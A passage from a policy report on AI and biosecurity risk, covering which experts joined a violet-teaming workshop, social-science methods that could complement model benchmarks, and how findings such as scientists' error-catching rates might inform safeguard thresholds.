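Money is not much of an obstacle. The pilot's grant came from a programme that gave workshop teams up to $75,000 each, according to the US National Science Foundation. Active Site's bench trial cost about 25 times as much.

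### Whether social scientists took part

The published categories of participants include terrorism experts and policy experts but not social scientists. Some of these experts may have trained in political science or sociology, but the report does not give anyone's discipline. Brandon Behlendorf, who is thanked in the report for advice on the design, has a doctorate in criminology, according to the University at Albany's *Brandon Behlendorf*. Among the organisers, Steph Batalis has a doctorate in biochemistry, according to CSET, and Ben Snyder has a bachelor's degree in economics, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ben Snyder*. So at least one social scientist influenced the exercise, but it is unknown whether any sat in a group.

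This might not matter much, because people who have run surveillance programmes know a lot about how institutions behave, perhaps more than a visiting sociologist would. The point about legal powers is an example of that knowledge. But their knowledge comes mainly from their own agencies. Someone who studies organisations might have asked whether tired staff would make the phone call on a holiday weekend after ten false alarms, and what evidence there was either way. Evans's case for wider expertise in reviewing research applies here too.

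The list also leaves out the people whose samples such a system would analyse. They might object to the monitoring, or stop cooperating after a few false alarms. Later workshops could reasonably invite them, since the National Science Foundation programme that paid for this one exists to build ethical, legal, community and societal considerations into new technology.

### What other methods could find out

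A workshop gathers what experts already believe, but researchers can use other social-science methods to collect new evidence about what people do. Each of these methods can answer questions that a model benchmark cannot, because a benchmark scores only the model's answers.

| Method | A question it could answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observing scientists who use AI | When the AI is wrong, who in the laboratory notices, and how? | People may behave differently when somebody is watching |
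| Interviews | Why do scientists use AI for some tasks and refuse to for others? | People misremember and misjudge what helps them |
| Histories of weapons programmes | What still held a programme back once it had instructions and materials? | There were few programmes, and the best-known ones predate language models |
| Organisational studies | If a worker reports something odd, does anybody act on it? | One institution may be a poor guide to another |

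Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes the first of these in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She wants researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI in their own experiments, what problems they run into and how they solve them. The National Academies or the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, could work with the scientists on this.

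The organisers of a randomised trial choose the task, and in Active Site's trial everyone worked alone. Under her proposal, an observer could instead follow experienced people for months as they worked among colleagues on problems they chose themselves. These observations could help with the dispute over tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey's view looks stronger if scientists who get stuck recover mostly by following the model's advice, while hers looks stronger if they mostly ask the technician at the next bench.

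However, observation would show what AI does for lawful, well-equipped laboratories, while a group in hiding would have fewer colleagues to ask. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley demands such evidence before any regulation. That is sensible for rules that would hinder a lot of useful research, but hard to defend for a pandemic precaution that would hinder research very little.

Interviews are quicker. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on science, mostly at their workplaces. They found three reasons people did not use AI for physical work: an error could ruin months of effort or put somebody in danger, the workplace made AI awkward to use, and people thought AI could not match an expert's skill and judgement. The second reason would not show up in a benchmark. A model may be able to answer a biochemist's question, but she can't easily stop to type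 it while she is hurrying between incubators and sterile workspaces to keep her cells alive.

The third reason is only an opinion. Only one of the 12 worked in biochemistry or cell biology, so the study is more useful for choosing questions to ask biologists than for predicting their answers. *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026), which also uses interviews, is closer to the subject because it covers scientists' creativity in automated biology.

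Analysts can use histories of weapons programmes to ask better questions about a new tool. Drawing on the Soviet programme and others, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would ask which stage of weapons development the tool speeds up, whether the effect reaches later stages, what new complications it brings and whether using it takes special expertise. A virology benchmark addresses part of the first question. She thinks that assessments which stop there have real consequences, and blames the same kind of mistake for several expensive and ineffective biosecurity projects after the attacks of September 2001. But a history of the Soviet weapons plant at Stepnogorsk can't show what its staff would have done with a good language model.

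That is partly a question about organisations. Researchers could study ordinary companies that keep their teams apart for commercial reasons, as secret weapons programmes do for security, and see whether AI makes up for what people are not allowed to tell each other. Such a study would be directly relevant to Sandbrink's argument that AI would especially help hidden programmes, and would not require access to weapons work. But a company is a much more supportive place to work than a cult, so the result would be only suggestive.

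### Slow work and fixed thresholds

A practical objection to all of this is that an AI company may have only a few weeks to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. The company would like a threshold, meaning a measured level of capability at which it has to act. It can set one with a benchmark, using a rule for what happens when the score passes 50%. But after a year of observation, the company would have notes about a model it has since replaced, and two researchers may read the notes differently.

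The complaint about speed is only partly right. Hou and colleagues planned on 45 to 60 minutes per interview, or 9 to 12 hours for all 12 people, although many interviews ran over and the analysis takes longer. The violet teaming sessions needed about three hours of discussion. Long observation is slow, but much of what researchers observe also changes slowly. A laboratory's habits of checking and reporting mistakes do not change every time a company releases a model, so researchers would not have to start again with each release.

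Thresholds are the harder problem. One reply is that social research can supply a number that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure has ten steps, a model gives wrong advice on one step in five, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Experienced scientists catch 80% of the mistakes and novices catch 20%. The chance of finishing is then:

- **Experienced scientist:** (1 − 0.2 × 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 66%
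- **Novice:** (1 − 0.2 × 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 17%

The model and its benchmark score are the same in both cases, but the scientist is almost four times as likely to succeed. A threshold based on the score alone would not account for this difference. Observers who counted how often different people caught a model's mistakes could help a company set different limits for different users. They would have to watch many experiments to get a reliable rate, and the rate might change as the mistakes became subtler.

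Some findings will never be expressed as numbers. For example, the phone call to the laboratory is a good idea that an agency could add to a checklist without deciding how risky the AI is. Numerical tests also depend on judgement, since somebody has to choose the score that triggers action. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) found few, if any, methods for assessing biotechnology's risks and benefits consistently and objectively, so there is no settled alternative to social research.

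Benchmarks and red teams are still the better tools for a release decision due in three weeks. The slower methods suit longer-lasting decisions, such as who should qualify for vetted access or what a health agency should do when its system raises an alarm.
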